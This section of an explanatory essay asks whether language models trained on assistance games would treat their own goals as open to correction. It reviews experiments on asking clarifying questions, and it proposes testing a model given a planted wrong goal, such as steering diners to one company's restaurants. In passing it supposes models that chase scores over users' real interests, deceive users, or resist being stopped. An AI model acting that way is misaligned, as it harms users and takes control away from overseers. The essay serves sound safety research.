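
### From ideal machines to language models

The theorems assume a machine whose payoff is the person's real reward and which has explicit probabilities for what that reward might be. Developers don't build either of these into a language model; they only adjust it until its replies score well. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell agreed with a description of assistance games as an analytical method for noticing problems in how people specify goals, which is a more modest use than predicting what a trained model will do.

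A model that pursues its user's goals and a model that pursues high scores can both learn to ask clarifying questions, and neither has to treat its own goals as open to correction. They would behave differently only in unusual cases, such as when asking doesn't raise the score or when an honest answer would lower it.

In one experiment, small neural networks learned to ask and answer questions without any specific reward for doing so. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of networks to collect objects on a grid. One network, the principal, was given the kind of object to collect, and the other, the assistant, often wasn't. Both received the same reward. In one version, an assistant that hadn't been given the target learned to ask by moving into the principal's view. The principal then answered by stepping towards the object only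 if the pair should collect it.

This supports the prediction that a shared reward leads to asking. It doesn't show that the assistant was uncertain about its goal in the sense the safety argument depends on, because the same training would also produce a fixed habit that earned points. In another version, ten people took the principal's place, and the assistant's learned behavior didn't always work with them. Their average score rose from 3.8 alone to 4.2 with an assistant, but in 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, the pairs did as well as two networks trained together.

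Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a language model on an assistance game, but leave the experiment for future work. The actions would be messages. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed a task hidden from the assistant. They expect the assistant to ask clarifying questions, and to have less reason to deceive because fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. For example, a programming assistant would have reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed if hidden tests checked for them.

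Several of the training methods described earlier already look much like this, including the one in the picture experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues. But the reward in such training is a score, which can diverge from the person's real interests, as it did when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator.

A model can also be uncertain without asking questions, even about a simple task. GPT-5.1, for example, was less confident with Literal Lisa but never asked her anything. Berant and colleagues' assistant asked less when questions carried a larger penalty, which would be expected whether a system's goal was to spare its user trouble or to get a high score. These experiments measure uncertainty about what a user has requested, and a model could have plenty of that while having no doubt about its own goals.

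Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a wrong goal, such as steering diners to one company's restaurants. They would train one copy to ask good clarifying questions and another to follow commands, then compare how strongly each still favoured the company. They would also need to check whether the first copy asked questions when it expected no reward for asking, whether it acted on answers that conflicted with the planted goal, and whether it stopped when told to after it became confident.

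None of the experiments above tests whether asking guards against a system with wrong goals. They cover fruit-collecting games, block building and conversations with a hidden specification, where systems that ask good questions also score well. Developers therefore have little experimental evidence that a model's questions show its goals are safe, or that its willingness to ask can replace a stop mechanism that works without its agreement.
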